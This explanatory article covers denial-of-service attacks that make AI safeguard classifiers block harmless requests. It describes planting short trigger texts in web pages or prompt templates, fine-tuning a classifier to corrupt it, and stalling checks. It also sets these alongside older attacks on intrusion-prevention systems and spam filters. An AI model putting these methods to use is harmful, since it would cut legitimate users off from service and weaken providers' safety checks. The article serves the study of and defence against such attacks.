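# Denial of service through false positives in AI safeguard classifiers

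## What is a safeguard classifier, and how can its mistakes be used as an attack?

Denial of service through false positives is an attack that makes an AI system's safety filter reject harmless requests, so that the people who sent them cannot use the service. The filter, called a safeguard classifier, is a model that judges whether a request, document, action or answer breaks a usage policy and can block it if it does. Companies that offer large language models (LLMs), such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run these classifiers mainly to keep people from getting help with weapons, cyberattacks and similar harms.

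A denial-of-service attack targets availability, which means that authorised users can get the service they are entitled to within an acceptable time. The best-known examples flood a server with traffic. An attack through false positives instead makes the safeguard refuse legitimate requests, so users can be denied service even when the servers have capacity to spare. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, described this form of attack on LLMs and argued that researchers had overlooked it because they focused mostly on attacks that get harmful requests through.

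### Where the checks sit

An input check examines the user's request before the main model starts to answer. An output check examines the answer, often while the main model is still producing it. Many AI systems also pull in text that the user did not write, such as web pages or files, and a check can cover that too. In an agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as running code or sending email, another check can examine a proposed action before it is carried out.

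According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company's checks review everything the model reads, including stored memory, search results, files and content from connected services. Text the user never typed, some of it written by strangers, can therefore cause a block.

A refusal can also come from the main model itself, which developers train to decline harmful requests. Researchers call this training safety alignment, and the user may see much the same apology either way. Zhang and colleagues count both as safeguards and tested both kinds, using Vicuna, a chat model with trained refusals, and Llama Guard, a family of standalone models that label a conversation safe or unsafe. An attacker has to target one or the other, searching either for text that makes Llama Guard more likely to output "unsafe" or for text that makes a chat model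 more likely to begin with a phrase like "I'm sorry". Text that works on one may not work on the other.

Because a classifier is a separate model, a developer can add, retune or remove it without retraining the main one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Programmers who call Claude from their own software can also tell a classifier's refusal from the main model's. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's refusal includes a machine-readable code and a policy category such as "cyber", while the main model's refusal arrives as ordinary text.

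### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier typically gives each item a score, which can be read as how likely the item is to break the policy, and blocks the item if the score reaches a set threshold. Classifiers that answer in words also have a score. For Llama Guard, it is the probability the model gives to the word "unsafe". A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier classifies as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

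Anthropic makes this trade openly. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that it considers likely benign and blocks anyway, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get an answer. The margin catches harmful requests that would otherwise slip just under the line. The harmless requests inside it are false positives, though not over-blocking in the strict sense of blocking more harmless requests than the policy intends, since here the developer intends it. (People disagree about which blocks deserve the name "false positive", especially for work that serves attackers and defenders alike.)

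Sometimes the safeguard gives no usable verdict because it crashes, times out or returns something the surrounding software cannot parse. The system fails open if it then lets the request through, and fails closed if it blocks the request. An attacker who can stall the classifier can exploit either design. If the system fails closed, stalling blocks legitimate requests, just as false positives do. If it fails open, stalling can get harmful requests answered.

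Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests a classifier blocks can be harmless even when its error rates look small. In an invented example, a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 49,950 | 9,940,050 | 9,990,000 |
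| All requests | 59,450 | 9,940,550 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 59,450 blocks, 9,500 are correct, or about 16%. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks and f the share of harmless ones that it blocks, then

share of blocks that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Raising the detection rate t to 100% increases the share of correct blocks only from 16.0% to 16.7%. To make even half the blocks correct at the original detection rate, the developer would have to lower the false positive rate f from 0.5% to about 0.095%. So when an operator sees a block, on these numbers the user probably meant no harm. The operator could also easily miss a new batch of wrongly blocked users among the many who are already wrongly blocked.

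### What a block sets off

The developer decides what happens when the classifier judges something harmful. The simplest outcome is a refusal instead of an answer. If the classifier reads the output as it streams, the answer stops partway through. Anthropic returns such a refusal as a successful response (HTTP status code 200) and warns developers that monitoring based only on error rates will miss it. A refused item in a batch job is also marked as succeeded. In the company's hosted agents, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle. A wave of refusals may therefore set off none of the alarms that an ordinary outage would, unless someone has arranged to count refusals.

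A milder outcome is a switch to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The user gets a notice and an answer from the weaker model, and the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Some flagged requests get no fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company simply blocks attempts to extract Opus 5's internal reasoning.

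A block can also cost the user money. Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories, which are biology, distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one) and the development of frontier LLMs. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose the categories where it finds its false-positive rates lowest, but a harmless user whose request is wrongly blocked in one of them is still charged for the refusal.

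Finally, a provider can record the verdict against the account and treat later requests from it with more suspicion. There is little public detail about this. Anthropic says it uses "account trust signals", among other things, to refine the safeguards on Opus 5 so that they block fewer legitimate requests. That is different from penalizing an account for having been flagged.

### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

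For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions.

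That last figure is the share of sessions in which any classifier fired, rightly or wrongly, so it is neither a false-positive rate nor a rate per request. If a session held 20 requests and each had the same independent chance of a trigger, a 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Real triggers surely cluster, though, because someone debugging a firewall will ask about firewalls repeatedly. The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that independent testers had prompts refused or rerouted at rates that varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench.

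Further safeguards covered work on frontier LLMs, and at first users could not see when they acted. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible and that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Visibility matters because users cannot report a block they do not know about.

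The rates have moved up and down several times since launch. Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June, after a report of a way around the safeguards prompted the US government to impose export controls. It brought the model back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August the company rewrote the rules that define its biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Fable 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it reports a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, yet fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

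Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, keeps the basic arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, cybersecurity flags still trigger a fallback to Opus 4.8 in most Claude applications, while biology flags lead to Opus 5, a change made before this release. Customers who build on the model through its API have to configure the fallback themselves. Security teams and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards if the flags disrupt their legitimate work. The page gives no session rate, so the "less than 5%" reported at the launch of Fable 5 can't be assumed to hold for the current model.

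### Attacks in two directions

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a harmful request past a safeguard, which requires a false negative. The person using it is normally the one sending the request, so they can rephrase and retry. An attacker who wants to deny service instead needs a false positive on someone else's request. To cause one, the attacker must first either put trigger text (text added so that the safeguard blocks the request) where the victim's AI system will read it or tamper with the safeguard.

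Zhang and colleagues write the goal down formally. Let f(m) = 1 mean that the safeguard blocks request m, and f(m) = 0 that it lets m through. The user's software joins the user's own words, u, to a stored template, t, before sending them. The attacker replaces t with an altered template t′ and wants, for every harmless u in some set,

f(u + t) = 0 and f(u + t′) = 1.

The user's words are the same in both cases. In a second version of the attack, the attacker leaves the template unchanged and corrupts the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, so that f itself changes. According to the paper, the attacker could gain access through a software flaw that lets them write to the user's files, a phishing message that offers a doctored template, a compromised component in a system of agents, or an insider who handles training data. All of these take some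 work. The need for access, which jailbreaks mostly do not face, is the main practical limit on the attack.

In other respects, causing a block is easier than jailbreaking. Developers layer their safeguards, so a jailbreak has to get past every layer and still extract something useful, whereas any single layer can block a harmless request. If four independent checks each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests, together they block about 2%. The mistakes of real checks overlap, so the true total would be lower, but it can't be lower than the rate of the worst check. The safety margin also helps an attacker who wants a block, because a harmless request's score doesn't have to rise as far to cross the threshold, while a jailbreak has to lower a harmful request's score further. How much easier this makes the attack depends on how readily added text moves the score, not just on the size of the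 margin.

An induced false positive is one that an attacker causes on purpose. Ordinary false positives are accidental, and usually occur because a request is close to something the policy forbids. Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers will sometimes block uses they are not meant to block, including debugging, patch management, log analysis and the reverse engineering of malware. Induced false positives can also occur on unrelated topics, because the attacker's text triggers the classifier. For example, Zhang and colleagues included mathematics problems and reading-comprehension exercises among their harmless requests.

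The two also require different measurements. Developers estimate the ordinary false-positive rate from typical traffic. The adversarial false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests blocked when an attacker has chosen part of the input, and it can be high even when the ordinary rate is low. With full access to the parameters of Llama Guard 3, Zhang and colleagues found trigger texts of about 30 characters that blocked over 97% of harmless requests. If an attacker could do as well against the imaginary service above and place such a text in 1% of its harmless requests, false blocks would rise from 49,950 a day to about 146,000, and the share of blocks that were correct would drop from 16% to 6%. A test on traffic without the trigger text would still show a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

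## What counts as denial of service, and how are such attacks classified?

Research on denial of service began with programs sharing a single computer. The resulting definition doesn't mention traffic or overload, although the best-known attacks are floods of traffic.

### Waiting too long for a shared service

Virgil Gligor's *A Note on the Denial-of-Service Problem* (1983) proposed a general definition of denial of service for operating systems and argued that no existing protection mechanism demonstrably solved the problem. Yu and Gligor's *A Formal Specification and Verification Method* (1988) restated the definition: one group of authorised users denies service to another if it makes a specified service unavailable to that group for longer than the intended and advertised waiting time.

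A service here is any data, program or hardware that people share. Its designer specifies what it does, who goes first when several users want it, and how long anyone should have to wait. Designers of time-sharing systems in that period rarely specified a maximum wait and only implied that users would get their turn eventually. If the designer specifies a maximum, software can detect denial with a timer set to that maximum plus the longest time the service takes. If the permitted wait is infinite, there can be no denial of service, because the designer hasn't promised that anyone will get the service.

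Gligor traced every case he examined to interuser dependency, his term for when a service works correctly for one user only if another user behaves properly. Some dependencies are legitimate, such as when two people edit the same file and affect each other, as the specification documents. A dependency is undesirable when the service's own mechanisms or policies create it between people who share nothing explicitly. For example, one process may use up a limited resource, forcing everyone else to wait until the process releases it.

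*Availability Policies*, a set of slides for the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, counts anyone with access to the service as a possible cause of the denial, whether or not the security policy grants that access.

Other definitions rely on intent. The Software Engineering Institute's *1997 Tech Tip* describes a denial-of-service attack as an explicit attempt to prevent legitimate users from using a service. Its examples include flooding and keeping a particular person from a service. Suppose thousands of people try to jailbreak a model, so the developer lowers the classifier's threshold, and the classifier then blocks some harmless users' requests. This isn't an attack under the Institute's definition, because nobody intended to deny those users service. Gligor's definition arguably does apply, because it doesn't require intent and one group's behaviour has made the service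 unavailable to another. Neither definition covers false positives that other users played no part in causing.

### User agreements

Yu and Gligor's main addition was that a service can't always prevent denial on its own, however fairly it shares resources. If a user takes a resource and never returns it, no rule about who goes next will help the users still waiting. The designer therefore has to specify user agreements, which are constraints on how people use the service. These are separate from the service itself, partly because it can't control what users do elsewhere and partly because one agreement may cover several services. One such agreement requires programs to request resources in a fixed order, so that they never wait for each other forever.

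For a service that lends out resources, part of the agreement comes down to counting. Let a stand for acquiring a unit and b for releasing one. After every step k in a user's sequence of calls, the acquisitions so far must at least equal the releases:

n_a(k) ≥ n_b(k) for every k.

The sequence a, b, a, a, b passes, but a, b, b, a fails at the third step, where the user releases something they no longer hold. The passing sequence ends with the user still holding one unit, so a user can obey this rule and still leave others waiting. Yu and Gligor therefore also require that, across all users' calls, every call that has to wait eventually resumes.

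They don't rely on users' good will, since code outside the service can check calls before they go through. An AI company's usage policy, enforced by an input check, has a similar structure, although its purpose is to prevent harm, not to protect other users' access. Such a policy does little against planted text. The person who puts trigger text on a web page may never have used the AI service or agreed to its policy. The check can't be relied on to catch the breach either, because the attacker is exploiting its mistakes.

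### Does a wrong verdict count?

On a literal reading of Gligor's definition, a false refusal counts as denial of service, because the user asked for an answer and still doesn't have it when the waiting time runs out. Yu and Gligor warn against defining denial of service by crashes, since a network can lose a machine without anyone losing service, and users can lose service while every machine stays up. They also cite Gligor's argument that people outside the affected group may not see the denial, so a system shouldn't rely on its operators alone to notice it. The argument fits Anthropic's refusals well, since developers receive them as successful responses.

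Under Yu and Gligor's definition, a refusal can count as denial of service even though it usually arrives quickly. They count it as denial when some users stop others from making progress, which means that the others' calls never finish, or cause others to receive incorrect service, which means that the service doesn't meet its functional specification. A refusal finishes the call, so the user has made progress in the technical sense. But if the service was supposed to answer harmless questions, a user whose harmless question is refused has received incorrect service.

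The waiting time matters again when the user can retry. Suppose that each attempt takes 10 seconds and the user can accept a wait of one minute, which allows six attempts. Suppose also that an attacker's text blocks 97% of attempts, about the rate Zhang and colleagues achieved against Llama Guard 3. If the attempts were independent, all six would fail with probability 0.97⁶, or about 83%. At an ordinary false-positive rate of 0.5%, six independent failures would practically never happen. Real attempts aren't independent, because similar text tends to get a similar verdict. Rewording a request can get around an accidental block, but it helps less when each attempt includes the attacker's text, which the user can't see.

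Part of the case against counting wrong verdicts as denial of service comes from the same report. Yu and Gligor separate the mechanisms that share a service among users from those that do the work, and they trace denial to the sharing. A classifier that misjudges a request looks more like faulty work. Leiwo, Aura and Nikander (2000), in *Towards network denial of service resistant protocols*, similarly credit Gligor with showing that denial of service in operating systems is a problem of resource allocation, not access control. A safeguard is closer to access control.

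These objections narrow the claim but don't defeat it. When one person's text in a shared source determines whether a stranger's question gets an answer, the service's own mechanism has made two unrelated users dependent on each other. This is the undesirable dependency Gligor had in mind, even though no resource has run out. Gligor's description fits less well when an attacker edits a template on the victim's own computer, because the attacker has simply broken in. Yu and Gligor hold in their 1988 report that all such tampering causes some denial of service, since corrupted information is no longer available to the people who need it. But the method in their 1990 paper, *A specification and verification method for preventing denial of service*, applies only to systems free of failures and integrity violations, so it gives no protection in this case.

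Gligor's definition also depends on what service is "advertised", and it makes more sense to judge this by what the developer says the service is for. Anthropic tells users that its classifiers will sometimes block harmless requests, so an occasional block on a request close to a forbidden topic is within what it advertises, but refusing nearly all of someone's mathematics problems isn't. On this reading, the definition covers induced false positives, which the flooding picture leaves out. If the developer were instead taken to promise answers only to requests that the classifier passes, a wrong verdict would never count as denial, just as an infinite waiting time rules out denial by definition, and even a service that answered nobody would be excused.

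### Where the attack lands and what it costs

Leiwo and colleagues cite Roger Needham for the view that good protocol design is the best way to prevent these attacks. Needham worked through the example of a vault's burglar alarm, which has a controller in the vault (the client), a network, and a server at the alarm company. An attacker might alter the server's software so that it ignores one client, flood the network, or replace the controller with one that always reports that all is well. In each case, the victim is the customer who pays for the alarm.

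Attacks on an AI service can be classified in much the same way. Corrupting the classifier's training is an attack on the server, and altering the template stored in the user's software is an attack on the client. Planted text is harder to classify because the network delivers it correctly. The nearest equivalent in the alarm system is a forged message that the server wrongly accepts.

Needham also distinguished selective denial of service from unselective denial, which anyone with dynamite can cause. Selective denial is harder to notice, but he thought it was easier to prevent, mainly by making messages anonymous so that an attacker can't pick out one customer's traffic. Planted text gets around that defence because the attacker chooses a subject or document and can affect the people who ask about it without seeing their traffic.

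Meadows (1999), in *A Formal Framework and Evaluation Method for Network Denial of Service*, looked at resource use. Her leading example is the SYN attack. To open an internet connection, a computer sends a short message called a SYN, and the server replies and reserves a place in a queue while it waits for confirmation. An attacker fills the queue by sending many of these messages with fake return addresses and never confirming. The server could require a digital signature on every opening message, but checking signatures takes a lot of computation, so the attacker could overload the server by sending invalid ones. A strong check can therefore give an attacker a new way to deny service, which is also the concern with sensitive safeguards.

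Her remedy is to begin with cheap, weak checks and leave the expensive ones until later. If a message goes through checks V₁, V₂ and so on, and δ(V) is the cost of one check, then the cost of getting as far as check j is

δ′(Vⱼ) = δ(V₁) + … + δ(Vⱼ).

A second total covers everything the recipient commits to by accepting the message, including the work of preparing a reply. The designer compares these totals with the capabilities an attacker would need to get a bogus message that far, and decides which combinations are tolerable. When Meadows applied this method to a key-exchange protocol called Station-to-Station, the protocol was vulnerable at the first message, because anyone able to send one could make the recipient perform computationally intensive cryptographic operations in response.

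On the attacker's side, she considers what they can do, not how much effort they use. Leiwo and colleagues compare effort more directly, with the rule that a client should have to do more work than the server.

The idea of tolerable combinations also applies to safeguards if harm is measured in lost answers. A developer might accept that someone who breaks into a user's computer can block all of that user's requests, but not that a forum post can do the same. The amplification factor, which is the harm divided by what the attacker spends, must be calculated separately. Meadows also describes "service spoofing", where the victim wrongly believes they have received a service. The Fable 5 safeguards that users couldn't see at first had a similar effect, though without an attacker.

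### Classifying network attacks

*A Taxonomy of DDoS Attack and DDoS Defense Mechanisms* (Mirkovic and Reiher, 2004) classifies distributed attacks, which use many machines, along more than a dozen axes. The axes for exploited weakness, filtering, victim type, impact and recovery are the more useful ones for safeguards. Many of the others concern how attackers recruit machines and disguise the source of traffic, which matters little here.

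A semantic attack exploits a specific feature or bug in a protocol or application, while a brute-force attack sends more apparently legitimate traffic than the victim can handle. The SYN attack is semantic because it exploits the server's practice of reserving a place in the queue as soon as a SYN message arrives. If the server stops doing that, a large enough flood of SYN messages can still overwhelm its network, but the attack is then brute force. Trigger text is closer to a semantic attack, since around 30 characters can be enough and repeating the request adds nothing. However, Mirkovic and Reiher define semantic attacks as consuming excess resources, which trigger text doesn't do, and a refusal may even save the provider the computation needed to write an answer.

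They first ask whether the defender can describe the attack traffic well enough to recognise it. A recognisable attack is filterable if the victim can drop all matching traffic and keep working. A web server can drop a flood of packets of a type it doesn't need, but dropping a flood of ordinary page requests would also cut off its visitors. In attacks on safeguard classifiers, fluent text on a relevant subject is much harder to distinguish from other input than a fixed string of odd characters, which is easy to recognise once someone has found it.

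A server can drop an attacker's packet and keep a visitor's because the two are separate. Trigger text arrives inside the victim's own request, so a filter that blocks the whole request denies the victim service, as the attacker intended. Even when the text is easy to recognise, the defender has to remove it and let the rest of the request through. Mirkovic and Reiher described a version of this problem in networks, warning that clever attackers might use filters as denial-of-service tools.

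The victim can be an application, a whole machine, a critical resource such as a router, a network, or infrastructure that the internet depends on. Induced false positives mostly resemble attacks on an application. Mirkovic and Reiher consider application attacks hard to detect because the volume of traffic is small and everything else on the machine keeps working. Similarly, an AI service under attack may refuse one group of questions and answer the rest normally. If many products use the same classifier, a single trigger text could affect all of them, which would make the attack more like one on infrastructure.

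Classified by impact, attacks are either disruptive, which aim to deny the service completely, or degrading, which take away part of it. All the attacks reported by 2004 were disruptive, but Mirkovic and Reiher thought that degrading ones could do immense damage because they might go undetected for a long time. In their example, an attacker ties up 30% of the victim's resources, some customers can't get through at busy times, and the dissatisfied ones go elsewhere. The victim may also spend money on more servers, which the attacker can cancel out with a stronger attack. If an attacker caused a classifier to refuse 30% of harmless requests, the service would lose customers too, but at quiet times as well as busy ones, and extra servers wouldn't help. The same attack is disruptive for a user whose every request contains trigger text.

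Mirkovic and Reiher classify recovery only for disruptive attacks. Sometimes the victim recovers as soon as the traffic stops, and sometimes a person has to intervene, such as by restarting a machine. They also allow for permanent damage to hardware, but had no reliable report of it. For trigger text, recovery depends on where the text is. Text on a web page stops causing harm once the system stops reading the page, unless the system has stored a copy. Text in a saved template keeps blocking requests until someone removes it, even if the attacker has left. If the attacker has corrupted the model itself, someone has to restore or retrain it. A lockout, such as a frozen account, can continue after the text is gone.

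### Classifying attacks on machine learning

Spam filters and intrusion detectors produced false positives long before chatbots had safeguards. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed a classification of attacks on such systems, and *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extended it. The classification has three independent axes, which give eight classes of attack. The first axis separates causative attacks, which change what the classifier learns by interfering with its training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit mistakes the trained classifier already makes. The second separates integrity attacks, which get harmful items past the classifier, from availability attacks, which deny legitimate use. The third is whether the attack targets a particular item or is indiscriminate.

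The 2006 paper defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, both false positives and false negatives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. The attacker might want an administrator to switch the system off. Needham described burglars using a similar tactic against an alarm. They cut the wire and wait nearby while the police and the owner arrive, find a faulty system and decide to fix it in the morning. By 2010 the definition had become denial of service "usually via false positives", in which the classifier wrongly filters out harmless items. One example is a merchant who wants an intrusion detector to block customers from reaching a competitor's online shop. Under this definition, causing mass false positives is an availability attack even if nothing overloads. The attack that Zhang and colleagues described in 2025 therefore belongs to an existing class, although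 its target was new.

Barreno and colleagues also describe the attacks as games. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, which turns training data X into a classifier f = H(X). In an exploratory game, the attacker then chooses how to generate the items that the classifier will judge. In a causative game, the attacker influences X as well. The result is the total cost of the classifier's decisions,

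Σ C(x, f(x), y),

where y is the correct label for item x. In an availability attack the high costs fall on false positives, and in a targeted attack they fall on only a few items. In these terms, altering a user's template is exploratory and corrupting the model through fine-tuning is causative.

A causative attacker may not need much of the training data. Barreno and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Kearns and Li about an attacker with complete control over a fraction β of the training examples. If the learner is supposed to reach an error rate of at most ε, the attacker can in general prevent this whenever

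β ≥ ε / (1 + ε).

For a target of 1%, that is just under 1% of the data. This is a worst-case bound and covers errors in both directions, so it can't be used to predict how many doctored examples it would take to raise a real safeguard's false-positive rate.

Exploratory availability attacks on the learning component itself were uncommon in 2010. Barreno and colleagues suspected that an attacker with no control over training would find easier ways to deny service. In their main example, which involves no false positives, a spammer forges the victim's address on a large campaign, and the victim's inbox fills with bounced messages and angry replies. They also imagined a case closer to a false positive, in which an attacker sends intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate computer, so that a prevention system blocks that computer. The poisoning attacks on spam filters that they studied in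 detail were all causative.

Exploratory denial of service has become more practical with AI systems that read other people's text. An email filter normally judges a message from one sender, but an attacker who plants text in what such a system reads can affect the verdict on someone else's request without altering the training data.

Barreno and colleagues treat the last axis as a spectrum. Targeted degradation, which affects chosen users or topics, falls somewhere in the middle. It affects far more than one particular request, but most users of the service would never notice it.

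The table places induced false positives on each axis. "Partial" means that some of the original definition applies, and "poor" means that the comparison would mislead.

| Axis | Where induced false positives belong | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum waiting time | The answer never arrives, although a refusal may arrive at once | Good, if incorrect service counts as denial |
| User agreements | The author of planted text may not be a user and has agreed to nothing | Poor |
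| Server, network or client | Server for a corrupted model, client for an altered template, no clear place for planted text | Partial |
| Defender's cost against attacker's capability | Lost answers, compared with access ranging from a public web page to the user's own files | Partial, because the original costs are for computation and the like |
| Semantic or brute force | Semantic, but without consuming extra resources | Partial |
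| Filterable or not | Depends on how recognisable the text is, and blocking the request completes the attack | Poor |
| Victim type | Application, or closer to infrastructure if many products share a classifier | Good |
| Disruptive or degrading | Degrading for the service as a whole, disruptive for a user whose every request is affected | Partial, because no capacity is tied up |
| Recovery | Automatic if the system stops reading the text, otherwise by human repair | Partial, because hardware damage has no equivalent |
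| Causative or exploratory | Causative if the attacker corrupts training, exploratory if they only add text | Good |
| Integrity or availability | Availability | Good |
| Targeted or indiscriminate | Anywhere from one request to all of them | Good |

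## Have protective filters been turned against legitimate users before?

An attacker can make network defences, spam filters and antivirus software cut off legitimate users by supplying false evidence of an attack. Most of what is known comes from experiments researchers ran on their own machines or on stored data, but two cases happened on the live internet.

### Forged traffic and intrusion prevention

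An intrusion-prevention system watches a network for signs of attack and blocks traffic that looks hostile. Some of these systems also "shun" the sender, refusing everything from its address for a while. But the sender of an internet packet fills in the return address and can enter a false one. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web pages, a forger can't complete the opening exchange because the server's reply goes to the false address. UDP, a simpler protocol, has no such exchange, so a single packet with a false address looks just like a genuine one.

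In April 2002 a member of the Firewall Wizards mailing list suggested half-hour bans for addresses that sent obvious attack traffic. In *RE: Intrusion Prevention Firewall*, R. DuFresne (2002) asked what would happen if the attacker forged the addresses of the company's business partners, or of sites its users needed. The trade publication Network Computing described a larger version of this attack, in which someone sends several thousand UDP packets that seem to come from every address the internet provider AOL owns. A system that blocked each apparent sender would then block AOL's customers.

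Both warnings were hypothetical, with no measured attack, but the recommended fixes were practical. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* told administrators not to block an address because of UDP or other traffic outside an established connection, and to keep any block short because many users' addresses change. It also advised them to block only the offending packet or stream if the system allowed it. Someone who forges a user's address then gains nothing, because that user's own traffic still gets through.

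### Allergy attacks on signature generators

Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, and by the early 2000s some spread faster than people could respond. Researchers therefore built systems that automatically generate blocking rules, called signatures, from suspicious traffic. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that an attacker could make such a system generate a signature that matches normal traffic, causing the network's own defences to block that traffic.

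The attack was tested on a system called Autograph. Autograph first looks for scanners, meaning addresses that make many failed connection attempts, and collects what those addresses send over successful connections. It then cuts this traffic into blocks and turns the most common blocks into signatures, without checking whether they are harmful. The attacker therefore makes enough failed attempts to count as a scanner, then connects successfully and repeatedly sends pieces of the ordinary web request they want blocked.

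Autograph also has a blacklist of byte sequences it may not use as signatures, which people compile by checking for false positives during a training period. Chung and Mok assumed the worst case for the attacker, in which the blacklist already covered all three of their target requests and five related ones. They got around it by sending random fragments of the request. If a fragment starts in the middle of a blacklisted block, Autograph may produce a new block that spans the boundary between two blacklisted ones and isn't contained in either.

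In each round, two attacking machines sent 30 fragments 50 times each. When the fragments were no shorter than Autograph's minimum block size, at least 8 of 10 rounds produced a signature, and one signature is enough to block the target request. Many of the signatures would have blocked every request from Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser. Chung and Mok tested Autograph on recorded attack traffic, without the background noise of a live network. They expected that an attacker could overcome that noise with about 20 machines.

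Comparing each new signature with a stored sample of normal traffic doesn't protect pages that don't exist yet. News sites often put the date in a page's address, and Microsoft numbered its security bulletins predictably, so an attacker could guess a future address and get a signature written for it. The signature would match nothing in the sample, so it would pass the check and then block the page once it appeared. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok described two more advanced attacks that such a comparison can't stop.

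A more accurate detector doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Chung and Mok worked through an attack on FLIPS, a system that writes a signature only after a detector with no false positives has confirmed a real attack. FLIPS then searches recent suspicious requests for the one that most resembles the attack. The attacker sends a harmless request with some gibberish added to make it look unusual, along with a real attack that contains a copy of that request. FLIPS picks the padded harmless request as its signature and blocks anything similar enough. It measures similarity as

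2C / (S₁ + S₂),

where C is the length of the longest string two requests share and S₁ and S₂ are their total lengths. With a 475-byte target request and 100 bytes of gibberish, the similarity between the signature and an ordinary visitor's request is 2 × 475 / (475 + 575), or about 0.90, which is well above the threshold for blocking. The detector is right that an attack took place, but the system blocks the wrong requests.

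Chung and Mok thought the underlying weakness was that these systems write signatures without working out which part of the traffic does the damage. Vigilante, which appeared safe from the attack, replays a detected exploit in an isolated environment and records how the input takes over the program. Its filter matches only input that would take over the program this way.

### Poisoning a spam filter

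SpamBayes is a spam filter that learns from a user's or an organisation's past mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, mounted a causative attack on it by sending emails full of ordinary words. The victim correctly labels these emails as spam, and the next time the filter trains on the mailbox, it learns to associate those words with spam.

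SpamBayes starts by giving each word a raw score. If s is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate emails that contain it, the score is

s / (s + h).

Suppose a mailbox holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the word "invoice" appears in 5 of the spam emails and 50 of the legitimate ones. The word's spam score is about 0.09. If an attacker adds 101 spam emails containing the word, its score rises to about 0.68. SpamBayes adjusts these scores for how often it has seen each word and combines the most informative ones into a score for the whole message. By default, it labels messages scoring up to 0.15 legitimate, those above 0.9 spam, and those in between "unsure".

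Each word's score is independent of the others, so adding words to an attack email never weakens it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best to include as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues call this a dictionary attack. One version used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups. When these emails made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000 messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the attack's size because each email was very long. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

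A focused attack tries to block a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker fills the attack emails with words the bid is likely to contain, such as the competitor's product and employee names. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target emails with a mailbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the target's words changed how the filter, SpamBayes, classified 60% of the targets. (The paper gives 300 emails as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) With 100 attack emails, or 2% of 5,000, and half the words guessed correctly, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time.

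They also tested two defences. The first trains small filters with and without each new email, and rejects the email if including it makes the filters perform much worse. In a preliminary test, this caught every dictionary-attack email without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam emails. But it couldn't distinguish focused-attack emails from ordinary spam, because a focused attack harms a message that hasn't arrived yet. For the same reason, testing against a sample of normal traffic doesn't catch an allergy attack on a future web page. The second defence adjusts the filter's thresholds to fit its training mail. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam category during a dictionary attack, but SpamBayes then labelled almost all spam "unsure", so the user would still have had to sort it.

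### Antivirus signatures in harmless files

Antivirus programs still recognise much malicious software by short sequences of bytes. In 2014 one such sequence, from an old virus called Stoned, appeared in the Bitcoin blockchain, the shared record of transactions that users of the currency store on their computers. Microsoft's antivirus program identified the file containing the sequence as malware and removed it. It is unclear who put the sequence there or why.

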